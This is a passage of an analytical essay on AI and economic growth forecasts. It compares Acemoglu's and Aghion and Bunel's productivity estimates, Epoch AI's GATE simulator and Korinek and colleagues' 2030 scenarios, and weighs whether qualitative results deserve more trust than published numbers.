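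**Exposure.** Acemoglu's 20 percent exposure figure comes from a study in which GPT-4 rated more than 19,000 work tasks. He counted only tasks where AI could affect more than half of the activities, and weighted occupations by their wages. Aghion and Bunel cite a similar study that found 18.5 percent in rich countries, and another that looked at workers' abilities instead of their tasks and found about 60 percent in the United States. They use the 60 percent without explaining why, and they assume that a share of tasks is about the same as a share of GDP. Exposure is the biggest difference between the forecasts and the one least supported by argument. If Aghion and Bunel used 20 percent, their forecast would fall from 0.68 to 0.23 points a year.

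**Profitability.** Both forecasts start from an estimate that computer vision would pay for itself in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies this share to all AI for the whole decade, and admits that extending it beyond computer vision is "not an innocuous step". Aghion and Bunel object that the 23 percent reflects current costs. The cost of computing has been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that pace the share would reach 50 percent within ten years. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost, since firms also need programmers and data. He calculates that if costs fell by 10 percent a year, the share would reach 30 percent and the TFP gain would be about 0.9 percent. Aghion and Bunel have the better argument, because a ten-year forecast shouldn't hold the cost of AI at its starting level, though their 50 percent may be too high.

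The two papers estimate the cost saving from the same three trials in different but reasonable ways. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 percent faster, and office workers with ChatGPT wrote short documents 40 percent faster. Customer service agents improved by 14 percent on average, though Aghion and Bunel point out that the gain settled at around 25 percent after a few months. Acemoglu averages the 40 and 14 percent figures and leaves out the programmers, whose task was narrow and unusually well suited to the tool. Aghion and Bunel average all three trials, using 25 percent for the customer service agents.

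**Labor share.** The labor shares differ because Aghion and Bunel took 57 percent from Acemoglu's first draft, and he later lowered it to 53.5 percent. With the higher share, the draft's ten-year total was 0.71 percent, the figure that the economics blog Marginal Revolution discusses in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

### An upper bound below a lower bound

Acemoglu describes 0.66 percent as "likely to be an upper bound". Firms have to reorganize before a new technology pays off, and small firms may adopt it slowly. The trials also covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to recognize. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder, since nobody has a large set of confirmed diagnoses to learn from, and AI trained on doctors' decisions would tend to match the average doctor. Acemoglu classifies about 27 percent of the exposed tasks as hard. He had no measurements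 for these tasks, so he halved the gain from the customer service trial, which makes the saving on them a quarter of that on the other exposed tasks. This brings the total down to 0.53 percent.

He also writes that accurate estimates of the inputs are "impossible" and asks readers to treat the results as "suggestive numbers". That caution fits a rough central estimate, but inputs this uncertain cannot support an upper bound. In a Fortune (2024) article for general readers, he repeated his estimates of 4.6 percent of tasks and 0.66 percent of TFP.

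Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by setting every input to its lowest or highest plausible value. They call 0.68 the median, though it comes from one chosen set of inputs, not a distribution. They suggest it may be a lower bound because it leaves out AI's help in producing ideas, but note that a lack of competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gains. They describe the exercise as "nothing more than a very first step". They repeated their estimates in a later Arab News op-ed, *Ignore the doomsayers*.

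They also checked the figure against history. Growth in output per worker rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's adoption of electricity in the 1920s and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the 1990s. Output per worker normally rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more, so the 0.68 figure for TFP is roughly consistent with both episodes. But the comparison assumes that AI will raise productivity about as much as electricity or computers did, which is most of what a forecast needs to establish.

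Taken literally, Acemoglu's upper bound is a tenth of Aghion and Bunel's lower bound. If AI adds 0.3 points a year, the gain will be above the first and below the second.

### Two years of newer evidence

The inputs describe the AI of 2023 and 2024. The office workers in the writing trial used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programmers' assistant ran on a model related to GPT-3. Korinek and colleagues collected newer figures for mid-2026, and by those figures some inputs are more out of date than others.

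- **Exposure** has moved furthest towards Aghion and Bunel. People already use Anthropic's Claude significantly for tasks that make up about 14 percent of work. This is a conservative figure, since it covers only one company's AI, counts assistance at half weight and uses data from late 2025. Acemoglu's 20 percent was meant to cover a decade.
- **Adoption** has also grown quickly. Acemoglu supported his caution with a finding that fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. By late 2025, 18 percent of firms used it. Most use it for only a few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI is involved about 10 percent of the time in the tasks it affects. That is below the 23 percent that Acemoglu expected, with most of his decade still to go.
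- **The saving per task** has changed least. Korinek and colleagues' values, which they base on field trials and leading firms, amount to a cost reduction of 26 to 36 percent, close to the 27 and 40 percent in the two forecasts.

The saving could still be much larger. Anthropic used Claude to estimate how much time people saved in their conversations with it, and found that healthcare assistance tasks took 90 percent less time. The company calculated from such figures that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. The Decoder reported that Anthropic roughly halved that estimate after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails. The original estimate also left out time that people spend on a task outside the conversation, such as checking the answer. Korinek and colleagues use a starting gain about a quarter as large as the one from the conversations.

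Multiplying the mid-2026 readings gives a TFP gain of about 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024. That is far too small to see in national statistics, but already two fifths to three fifths of Acemoglu's upper bound for ten years. If firms merely doubled their use of AI on the tasks it already affects, the total would be about 0.5 to 0.75 percent, so his upper bound looks too low. However, the 10 percent figure for use is a judgment, and a lower one would weaken this conclusion. Reaching Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent would take roughly twenty times the gain so far, and the new readings neither support nor rule out their forecast.

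Korinek and colleagues chose three sets of inputs for 2030 without assigning them probabilities, and used the 2024 forecasts as benchmarks for the lower two. The MIT Stone Center converts the results into 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 extra percentage points of annual TFP growth. The lowest is nearly twice Acemoglu's figure, and the highest is about thirty times his figure.

### What the shared formula settles

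All these results are positive because the formula multiplies four positive numbers. They measure only productivity, so welfare could still fall. Acemoglu separately considers products that people pay for but would prefer not to exist. In one experiment, students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others did, but would also pay $19 a month to get everyone they knew off it. He extends this to digital advertising and cybersecurity and calculates, in what he calls a "very speculative" attempt, that AI could raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent.

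The formula is more useful as a short list of quantities to measure than as a forecast. Economists whose forecasts differ by a factor of ten can find out that they mainly disagree about exposure, and surveys can then narrow the gap. The forecast is much less reliable than any single input because the errors multiply. If the first three inputs are each 1.5 times too high, the result is 3.4 times too high.

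Other forecasters have reused the formula with different inputs. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, that keeps the 23 percent for profitability but assumes AI affects 40 percent of GDP. The group projects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, twice Acemoglu's.

The formula doesn't include time, so forecasters also have to assume how many years the gain will take. Economists at the IMF applied the formula to Europe with almost exactly Acemoglu's values for exposure, profitability and cost saving, but spread the gain over five years instead of ten. That choice alone doubles the annual figure. Their forecast was 0.2 percentage points a year, about three times his.

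## Simulations whose authors disclaim the numbers

Acemoglu assumed that AI's gains would take ten years, as did Aghion and Bunel. GATE, a simulator that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, instead calculates the timing from how much it would be worth spending on computing. In its default run, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, two of its developers, call that figure "extremely unlikely" in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) but defend the model's qualitative results.

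### How GATE turns computing into growth

GATE joins a model of AI development to a standard model of the economy, much as Nordhaus's DICE joins the climate to the economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three steps:

1. The economy spends part of its output on chips, data centers and research into better hardware and algorithms. This builds up effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it.
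2. Effective compute goes either to training AI systems or to running them. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. More running supplies more digital workers for the tasks that AI can already do.
3. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, and part of it pays for the next round of spending.

In GATE, an imaginary planner makes all the decisions, choosing the path of saving and investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Every growth rate in the model therefore depends on the world spending what this planner would spend. In the default run, the planner knows in advance what each amount of computing will achieve. Building too quickly costs extra, and users can add a fixed resource such as land. Technology outside AI does not improve.

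### Fast growth before full automation

Potlogea and Ho write that they designed GATE for qualitative insight, not precise prediction. They defend the result that growth accelerates well before AI can do everything.

| Run | Tasks that AI can do | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | may exceed 20% a year |
| Default | 50 to 70% | above 30% a year |
| With three added frictions | 40% | 12% a year |
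| With three added frictions | about 100% | above 30% a year |

The first friction is that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they do less of it. The second is that investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The third, a deliberately pessimistic assumption, is that workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one. Even with all three frictions, growth when 40 percent of tasks are automated matches the fastest growth of East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

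Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to restrain growth more than this. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so scarce tasks limit output, but they report that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

Even with unlimited AI labor on the tasks that AI can do, weak links cap the gain from a fixed amount of automation. The next table shows that cap at GATE's elasticity, in multiples of the original workforce.

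| Tasks automated | If displaced workers move to other tasks | If they stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 350 | 35 |

At 30 percent automation, AI can make the workforce worth at most 2.5 times its original size. An economy under that cap could not grow by 20 percent a year for long, so growth at this rate depends on automation continuing quickly. From 30 percent, automating another percentage point of tasks raises the cap by about 3.6 percent. If labor earns 60 percent of income, automating one more point in a year adds roughly 2 percentage points to growth, and automating ten more adds roughly 22, before counting any extra machines.

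The 20 percent figure therefore reflects how fast the planner is automating at that moment. An economy that reached the same 30 percent slowly could grow at close to its usual rate. The planner's pace depends on its spending, which is the part of GATE that fits reality worst.

### The $25 trillion puzzle

In GATE's default run, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of its output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data center project, which would be a fiftieth of the size even if OpenAI spent all the money in one year. Technology companies actually spend closer to $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, so GATE's figure is about 60 times too high.

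The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value every year. Half a year's wages is therefore a reasonable price for bringing full automation forward by a year or two.

Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why investors don't behave like the planner, but they have not identified the main cause. Letting developers capture only part of the value of their research barely changes the 2025 figure. Adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15 percent of world output, which is still around 40 times actual spending. Other possible explanations they list include future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits, the cost of robots and conformism among investors. They also concede that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

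Potlogea and Ho nevertheless think GATE should change people's minds somewhat about growth, and even about whether the world is investing too little, because critics attack the model from both sides. Skeptics point out that it leaves out slow adoption, robotics and market power, while some AI researchers complain that it leaves out rapid self-improvement in software and all technical progress outside AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is a mistake to be extremely confident in either direction, for example by putting the chance of growth above 30 percent a year this century at less than 1 percent or more than 99 percent.

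Criticism from both sides is weak support for GATE, because the errors need not cancel out. The only error anyone can measure is in investment, which is actually a sixtieth of the model's level. The planner's higher spending speeds up automation, which makes growth too fast. The gap also weakens the finding that bottlenecks matter less than expected, because that finding covers only the bottlenecks Potlogea and Ho tried, and something else is holding investment down. If AI is harder to build or less profitable than GATE assumes, growth will also be slower than in the model. If investors are too timid, the model may be right about what AI is worth, but actual investment is still far below the level it assumes.

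Their conclusion is modest: a standard model that accelerates under many different settings is a reason not to put the chance of explosive growth near zero. That argument doesn't need an accurate figure for 2025, but the dated forecast does. The 23 percent for 2027 was conditional on investment that did not happen.

Potlogea and Ho could have kept adding frictions to GATE until its growth rates looked normal, but they worried that this would amount to "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome", so they left the frictions optional. That worry is reasonable for growth in 2027, which nobody could observe when they wrote, but less reasonable for investment in 2025, which can be looked up. It would be ordinary calibration to adjust the frictions until GATE reproduced actual investment and then see how much growth was left.

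### Three American economies in 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, who name GATE as one of the benchmarks for the most extreme scenario. The scenarios cover only the United States and end at the start of 2030.

In their model, the user chooses how fast AI improves and spreads, whereas GATE calculates both. The user also chooses how disruptive AI is for workers, and the model then calculates the effects on output, wages and jobs. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs.

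| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
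| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all work that involves AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. On Korinek and colleagues' readings for mid-2026, that share was 1.4 percent. It has to triple in three and a half years to reach the modest scenario and rise more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

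In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity is 13 percent higher than without AI, which accounts for less than half of the extra GDP. Most of the rest comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger. The size of that increase depends on how strongly savers and investors respond to higher returns, which Korinek and colleagues neither measured nor varied between the scenarios. They chose a stronger response than five years of saving at past rates would imply, because AI runs largely on computing equipment, which world markets can finance quickly.

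They then reran the extreme scenario with weaker and stronger responses. The gain in GDP ranged from 21 to 43 percent. The average wage ranged from 9 percent below its path without AI to 30 percent above it, so whether AI raises or lowers the average wage depends on the strength of the response. Workers' share of income fell in every run.

The model also gives no reason to expect growth to stay at 15 percent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive page that accompanies the paper, describes an economy that doubles every 4.5 years, which would require that rate to continue. But in the model, the range of tasks that AI affects and people's use of it both follow S-shaped curves that level off. In the extreme scenario, the share of work that involves AI is rising by about 13 percentage points a year at the start of 2030, and if the curves continued, it would be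 rising by about 7 points a year at the start of 2032. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots, which could extend automation to physical work.

They state that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them", but they think nobody can rule out any of the three yet. All three start from the same readings for 2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027.

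In a survey that accompanies the paper, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expect of AI, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. This shows which scenario is closest to public opinion, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities. Respondents also disagreed about how much time AI will save. About 30 percent expect it to save none even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expect it to cut the time at least in half.

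### A model that cannot produce a singularity

Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback loop that drives the explosive models, in which better technology leads to more or better AI. In their model, research receives a fixed share of GDP, so AI helps research only by making the economy larger, and the resulting ideas make people more productive without improving AI. In the extreme scenario, the larger research budget would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but the increase by 2030 is only 0.6 percent.

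AI self-improvement can enter the model only through the productivity gain that the user chooses, where Korinek and colleagues describe it as "hard-coded." They write that the model cannot generate a singularity and that its estimate of AI's effect on research is probably a lower bound. Anthropic says that more than one outside reviewer made the same criticism.

The absence of a singularity from all three scenarios is therefore not evidence against one. Korinek also co-authored Davidson and colleagues' paper, which came out four months earlier and includes the six-year singularity. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the earlier one is about the feedback that the scenarios leave out.

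GATE has a similar limit. Potlogea and Ho explain that AI software cannot improve very rapidly on its own in their model. Its efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy were growing by more than 1,000 percent.

### What the scenarios are for

The authors were just as careful with reporters. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, co-author Peter McCrory says that part of the value of modeling scenarios "is so that you can do scenario planning" and that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* reports that the authors don't predict which outcome is more likely.

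Some economists doubt that the extreme scenario should be included. Several of the paper's reviewers thought it should be read as a thought experiment, though others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, objects that the model calculates only what the economy can produce. If nearly one in eight workers were unemployed, many people would spend less, and firms might not be able to sell all they could produce. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this omission, which matters most in the extreme scenario.

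Nolan also describes an essay by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who dismiss double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll, whose earlier research supplied the model's link between returns and capital, thinks a growth explosion would need five things to go right, including much faster adoption than for any earlier technology and enough demand for whatever AI makes cheap. He and Imas argue against the idea that people could be ten times richer in 15 years, which would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. With both figures compounded annually, the extreme scenario reaches that rate only in its final year. Doubts that such growth could last 15 years therefore do not directly challenge the scenario, but doubts about fast adoption do.

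### How $44 trillion became a forecast

Anthropic's interactive page converts the three results into a 2030 GDP of $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices. Without AI, GDP would be about $33.5 trillion.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, used the largest figure in a lecture at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He said $44 trillion, compared with just over $30 trillion now, "sounds very outlandish", but "it's implicated by the technology continuing to get better". Reuters confirmed the remarks in *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026).

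That condition is much looser than the paper's. AI keeps getting more capable in all three scenarios, and in the modest one GDP reaches only $34.1 trillion. Reaching $44 trillion also requires very fast adoption, large gains on each task and a great deal of new capital.

Reuters described the figure as the work of an internal company model "forecasting" what AI could do. The model had been public for over a month, and its authors state that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's. Other outlets changed the number's meaning further:

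- The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reported that output could "nearly double". The rise from today's level is less than half.
- 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese wire report, credited AI with raising output by nearly 50 percent. That includes growth that would happen anyway, and AI's own contribution in the scenario is 32 percent. The report did keep the condition that AI continues to advance, and it noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.
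- 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, called the figure a prediction and at one point gave the extra GDP as 15.4 percent, which is the growth rate.
- EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) kept the condition in its headline. Eight days later the same outlet ran *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), which replaced the scenario with "singularity-like conditions".

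The link to a singularity came from the lecture itself. In the text of the lecture, which Clark (2026) published two days later in *Import AI 477*, he tells the audience that "The singularity is here". He means scientific progress so fast that people struggle to keep up, and his definition does not require infinite output. Several of these reports nevertheless gave readers the impression that a singularity might bring a $44 trillion economy, based on a model that cannot produce a singularity in the economists' sense.

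Clark's own expectations have been lower. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent. In September 2026 he told NPR that AI would spread through the economy more slowly than people think. He sounded less sure in Bangkok, where he told Bhatt that "Diffusion could be unusually rapid" (*Bangkok*). Growth of 3 to 5 percent from mid-2026 would put American GDP at about $35 trillion to $37 trillion at the start of 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

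## Whether qualitative results deserve more trust than numbers

Most economists who model AI and growth trust their qualitative result much more than the number they publish with it. Korinek and colleagues, for example, disclaim their numbers. The table pairs each qualitative result with its number, and the last column gives one effect of changing an assumption, the data or the draft.

| Source | Qualitative result | Number published | Disclaimer | Effect of a change |
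|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population growth speeds up as population rises | Infinite population on 13 November 2026 | Holds only if the old pattern continues | Families had fewer children, and growth slowed |
| Roodman | Growth of world output accelerates | Singularity in 2047 | Indicates a direction only | Other data moved the date to 2041 or 2060 |
| Nordhaus | Growth takes off if machines replace labor easily | 20% growth in 2100 | "Tentative" | The slower trend since 1990 gives about 2215 |
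| Acemoglu | AI raises productivity slightly | 0.66% over ten years | "Suggestive numbers" | Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure triples it |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI raises productivity growth substantially | 0.68 points a year | "A very first step" | Acemoglu's exposure figure cuts it to 0.23 |
| Potlogea and Ho | Growth accelerates well before full automation | 23% growth in 2027 | "Extremely unlikely" | Frictions slow growth but do not prevent the acceleration |
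| Jones and Tonetti | Weak links delay the acceleration | 2.5% growth by 2075 | "The numbers may change" | A new draft removed the central case's singularity |
| Davidson and colleagues | Growth accelerates if feedback outweighs diminishing returns | Singularity within six years | "Illustrative" | Halving the starting growth rates doubles the wait |
| Korinek and colleagues | AI raises output and lowers workers' share of income | 15.4% growth in 2030 | "Not predictions" | A weaker investment response turns a wage gain into a loss |

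The simplest argument for trusting the qualitative results more than the numbers is that the qualitative results changed less. But some qualitative results did change. Population growth went from accelerating to slowing, and Jones and Tonetti's central case changed growth regime between January and March.

### The case for predicting patterns

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that economists can predict patterns but not particular events. Market outcomes depend on facts scattered among millions of people, which no observer can collect. Hayek compared this to watching a ball game. A spectator who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what sort of moves to expect, but cannot predict the result without knowing each player's concentration and health at every moment.

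Hayek valued algebra because it can describe the general character of a pattern even when nobody knows the numerical values. He thought it was a mistake to expect the same equations to supply those values. He preferred true but incomplete knowledge to "a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false".

Hayek's example of a spectator at a game illustrates the difference between a threshold condition and a singularity date well, but it fits the economics of AI imperfectly. Hayek thought the main difficulty was collecting the facts, and that anyone who had them could predict fairly easily. Economists studying AI also disagree about the theory, including whether human tasks will remain scarce and whether better AI speeds up its own improvement. The spectator also relies on the rules staying the same during the game. The rules changed for the 1960 population forecast, and both the pattern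 and the date it predicted turned out wrong.

Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) gave economists a way to derive qualitative results. Samuelson wanted theorems that data could contradict even if nobody knew the size of any effect. According to Backhouse's *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis* (2015), Samuelson derived these theorems mainly from two assumptions. The first is that people and firms maximize something. A firm that maximizes profit, for example, will not hire more workers because wages have gone up. The second is that an equilibrium is stable, so the economy returns to it after a disturbance.

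The second assumption is a problem for models of explosive growth. When the feedback in Davidson and colleagues' condition sums to 0.75, the loops multiply an outside increase in AI labor by 1/(1 − 0.75), or four. At 1.33, the sum in their six-year simulation, the same formula gives about −3, which is meaningless because each round of feedback is larger than the last and there is no final total. Samuelson could exclude such cases because unstable positions do not last and economists rarely observe them, but a forecaster of hyperbolic growth cannot, because the forecast is about instability.

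In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the econometrician Charles Manski proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He gives the example of the 2010 American health care reform. The Congressional Budget Office predicted that it would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, while a former director of the office predicted that it would increase them by $562 billion. Neither gave a margin of error.

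Acemoglu did better, as did Aghion and Bunel, because they attached caveats and a range to their estimates. Both also estimate a positive effect, but their agreement isn't evidence that the effect is positive, because they share a formula that multiplies four positive numbers and so always gives a positive result.

Under Manski's law, weaker assumptions make a conclusion more credible, but qualitative results do not always rest on weak assumptions. In the 1990s, analysts at the research organization RAND estimated that reducing American cocaine use by 1 percent would cost $34 million through treating users and $783 million through controls in the countries that produce the drug. A rival institute put the cost of intercepting cocaine in those countries at a few tens of millions. A committee that Manski chaired reviewed both studies and found that plausible changes to RAND's assumptions could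 change its main qualitative conclusions as well as its figures.

A qualitative result deserves more trust than a number only if it depends on weaker assumptions, and that has to be checked case by case.

### A threshold is also a number

In *Samuelsonian Economics* (2002), the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey makes the opposite case to Hayek's. She calls most growth theory "drivel" and complains that a qualitative theorem only connects assumptions to conclusions. An effect exists under one set of assumptions and not under another, and nobody learns anything about the world until somebody measures it. She writes that physicists ask how large an effect is, while economists ask whether it exists. Knowing that a forgotten birthday will annoy your lover somewhat is no use if you need to know whether your lover will leave.

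The feedback from AI to AI research illustrates her point. Almost everyone agrees that it is positive, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth." Whether growth runs away depends on how strong the feedback is, which has to be estimated. Davidson and colleagues' threshold of 13 percent automation relies mainly on returns of 5 for chip research. With returns of 1, the threshold would be 28 percent.

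Some of the necessary estimates do not exist yet. Cunningham and colleagues list two as future work: an empirical estimate of the acceleration condition that includes economic feedback, and a measurement of returns to research when growth is not steady. The second matters because growth would not be steady near a singularity. Coey expects AI to change returns to research by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If so, the economy's distance from the threshold would change for reasons that cannot be found in past data.

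Calculating the threshold for explosive growth takes fewer inputs than forecasting its date, and those inputs do not always have to be precise. If the returns to chip research are anywhere from 1 to 5 and the other inputs are right, an economy with 10 percent automation in every sector is below the threshold and one with 30 percent is above it. A more precise estimate of the returns would matter only if automation were between 13 and 28 percent.

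This also answers part of McCloskey's complaint. She doesn't object to equations that can be filled in with measured values, and she praises the economist Robert Solow for one that separated technology's contribution to growth from investment's. Davidson and colleagues' condition can also be filled in with measured values. The symbols in Trammell and Korinek's summary table are closer to what she dislikes.

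### An elasticity just below one

A threshold is harder to defend when it depends on the form of the equations. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, an economy that automates 20 percent of tasks in every sector stays above Davidson and colleagues' threshold forever, but with any lower elasticity it eventually falls below the threshold unless automation continues. No measurement could establish that the elasticity is exactly one rather than 0.99.

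Short-range forecasts can be much less sensitive than long-run results to the assumed elasticity of substitution. Elasticities of 0.5 and 2 give almost the same gain from 10 percent more software, but they lead to different regimes in the long run.

However, a tiny difference in elasticity takes time to have any effect. The next table applies the formula for scarce human tasks to that economy with 20 percent automation, holding the human workforce and the share of automated tasks fixed. It shows how much AI labor would have to grow to bring the economy back down to the threshold, and how long that would take if AI labor tripled every year.

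| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in AI labor before the economy falls below the threshold | Time if AI labor triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never falls below | never |
| 0.95 | 11,000-fold | 8.5 years |
| 0.9 | 83-fold | 4 years |
| 0.8 | 7-fold | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 5 months |
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 2 months |

The objection is strong because the evidence points to elasticities well below one. At 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, the original threshold is useful for only a couple of months of rapid AI progress. After that, the pace of further automation matters instead. The objection would be weak if it were only that nobody can prove the elasticity is exactly one, since a value of 0.99 would make no practical difference for decades.

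The equation for research involves a similar choice, as Ord's logarithm and Trammell's limit on parallel work both show. Trammell starts from the point that a country that doubles all its factories, workers and land can at least double its output, while two research teams that do the same work produce only one useful blueprint, because anyone can copy it.

### What a regime implies for the next twenty years

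A growth regime describes the long run, but most decisions concern the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti's central case stopped producing a singularity between drafts, yet its projected income for 2040 barely changed. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation with 10 percent automation, output eventually doubles every year without a singularity. Someone told only that the economy was below the threshold for a singularity might reasonably but wrongly conclude that little would happen.

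The regime is more informative when the economy is far from the threshold. In the equation behind the 1960 forecast, growth that starts at 2 percent a year rises to 3.3 percent after twenty years if the exponent e is 1, but falls to 1.4 percent if e is −1. That difference would matter to any government planning its pensions or debt.

The regime also determines how a one-time boost affects later growth. If AI permanently makes researchers 25 percent more productive, the effect on the growth rate fades when feedback is weak and builds when it is strong. A forecast for 2040 may look the same in both cases, but how it should be extended to 2080 depends on which case holds.

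### When effects pull in opposite directions

Often a model doesn't even determine whether a quantity will rise or fall. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, for example, the average wage could do either. AI replaces workers, which lowers wages, but it also attracts investment that makes the remaining workers more productive. The average wage rises only if the second effect is larger.

To find the sign of an effect in a system of equations, an economist has to add up many terms, and the sign is certain only if all the terms have the same sign. With ten equations, a single step of the calculation can involve 3.6 million terms. Buck and Lady (2015) report in *A New Approach to Model Verification, Falsification and Selection* that Samuelson thought such agreement too unlikely to take seriously, so he turned to maximization and stability to help determine signs.

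Different assumptions can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect from the same data. Manski and Daniel Nagin studied whether young offenders in Utah were more likely to reoffend if judges sent them to residential facilities. If judges choose the sentence that minimizes reoffending, the data imply that confining everyone would lead to more reoffending than confining no one. If judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the same data suggest the opposite. Without any assumption about how judges choose sentences, the data support few conclusions.

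Buck and Lady propose testing signs together instead of one at a time. In one of their examples, three variables affect one another, and the theory specifies only that nine coefficients are positive. The nine resulting effects have 512 possible combinations of signs. Buck and Lady found that the theory allows only 102 of them, so observing any of the other 410 would refute it, even though the theory fixes none of the nine signs individually.

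Economists of AI already use simple versions of this method. Jones and Tonetti's evidence for an elasticity below one combines two signs, the rise in computing power and the fall in computers' share of income. Neither is informative alone, and neither has to be estimated precisely. Nordhaus's tests are another example, since six signs together are harder to explain away than a single falling statistic, which could have many causes.

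### Results without a date

A result with no date is hard to refute. Davidson and colleagues call their finding "a statement about possibility", and slow growth cannot contradict it because the economy may not have reached the threshold yet. We can tell that von Foerster and colleagues were wrong because they gave a date.

Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can still be falsified, but in *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964) he had already described a conflict between understanding complex systems and demanding strict falsifiability. The main example in his Nobel lecture shows how serious that conflict can be. He rejected the theory that total demand determines employment, while admitting that it was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative support. He preferred his own explanation, that wages and prices were out of line across industries, and said that nobody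 could measure by how much. Someone who disagreed with Hayek could use the same argument to protect a different theory.

He did at least say that a general rise in wages that caused no unemployment, with the money supply constant, would count against him. Economists can test threshold conditions in the same way. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, automating 20 percent of tasks in every sector leads to a singularity after nine years. If the economy reached that level of automation and AI labor was growing no faster a decade later, their calibrated model would be wrong. Economists can test some parts of the model sooner, including the returns to research and the elasticity.

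A qualitative result that can't be tested until automation reaches 20 percent doesn't help anyone decide what to believe before then. Numerical forecasts for next year can be checked much sooner, which makes them useful even when nobody believes them. GATE's figure for investment in 2025 was wrong by a factor of about 60, and that error is the best evidence so far about what the model lacks.

### Publishing a number and disclaiming it

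An uncharitable explanation for the table at the start of this section is that authors get attention by publishing a date and can claim credit if it proves right, while the disclaimer that it is not a forecast protects them if it proves wrong.

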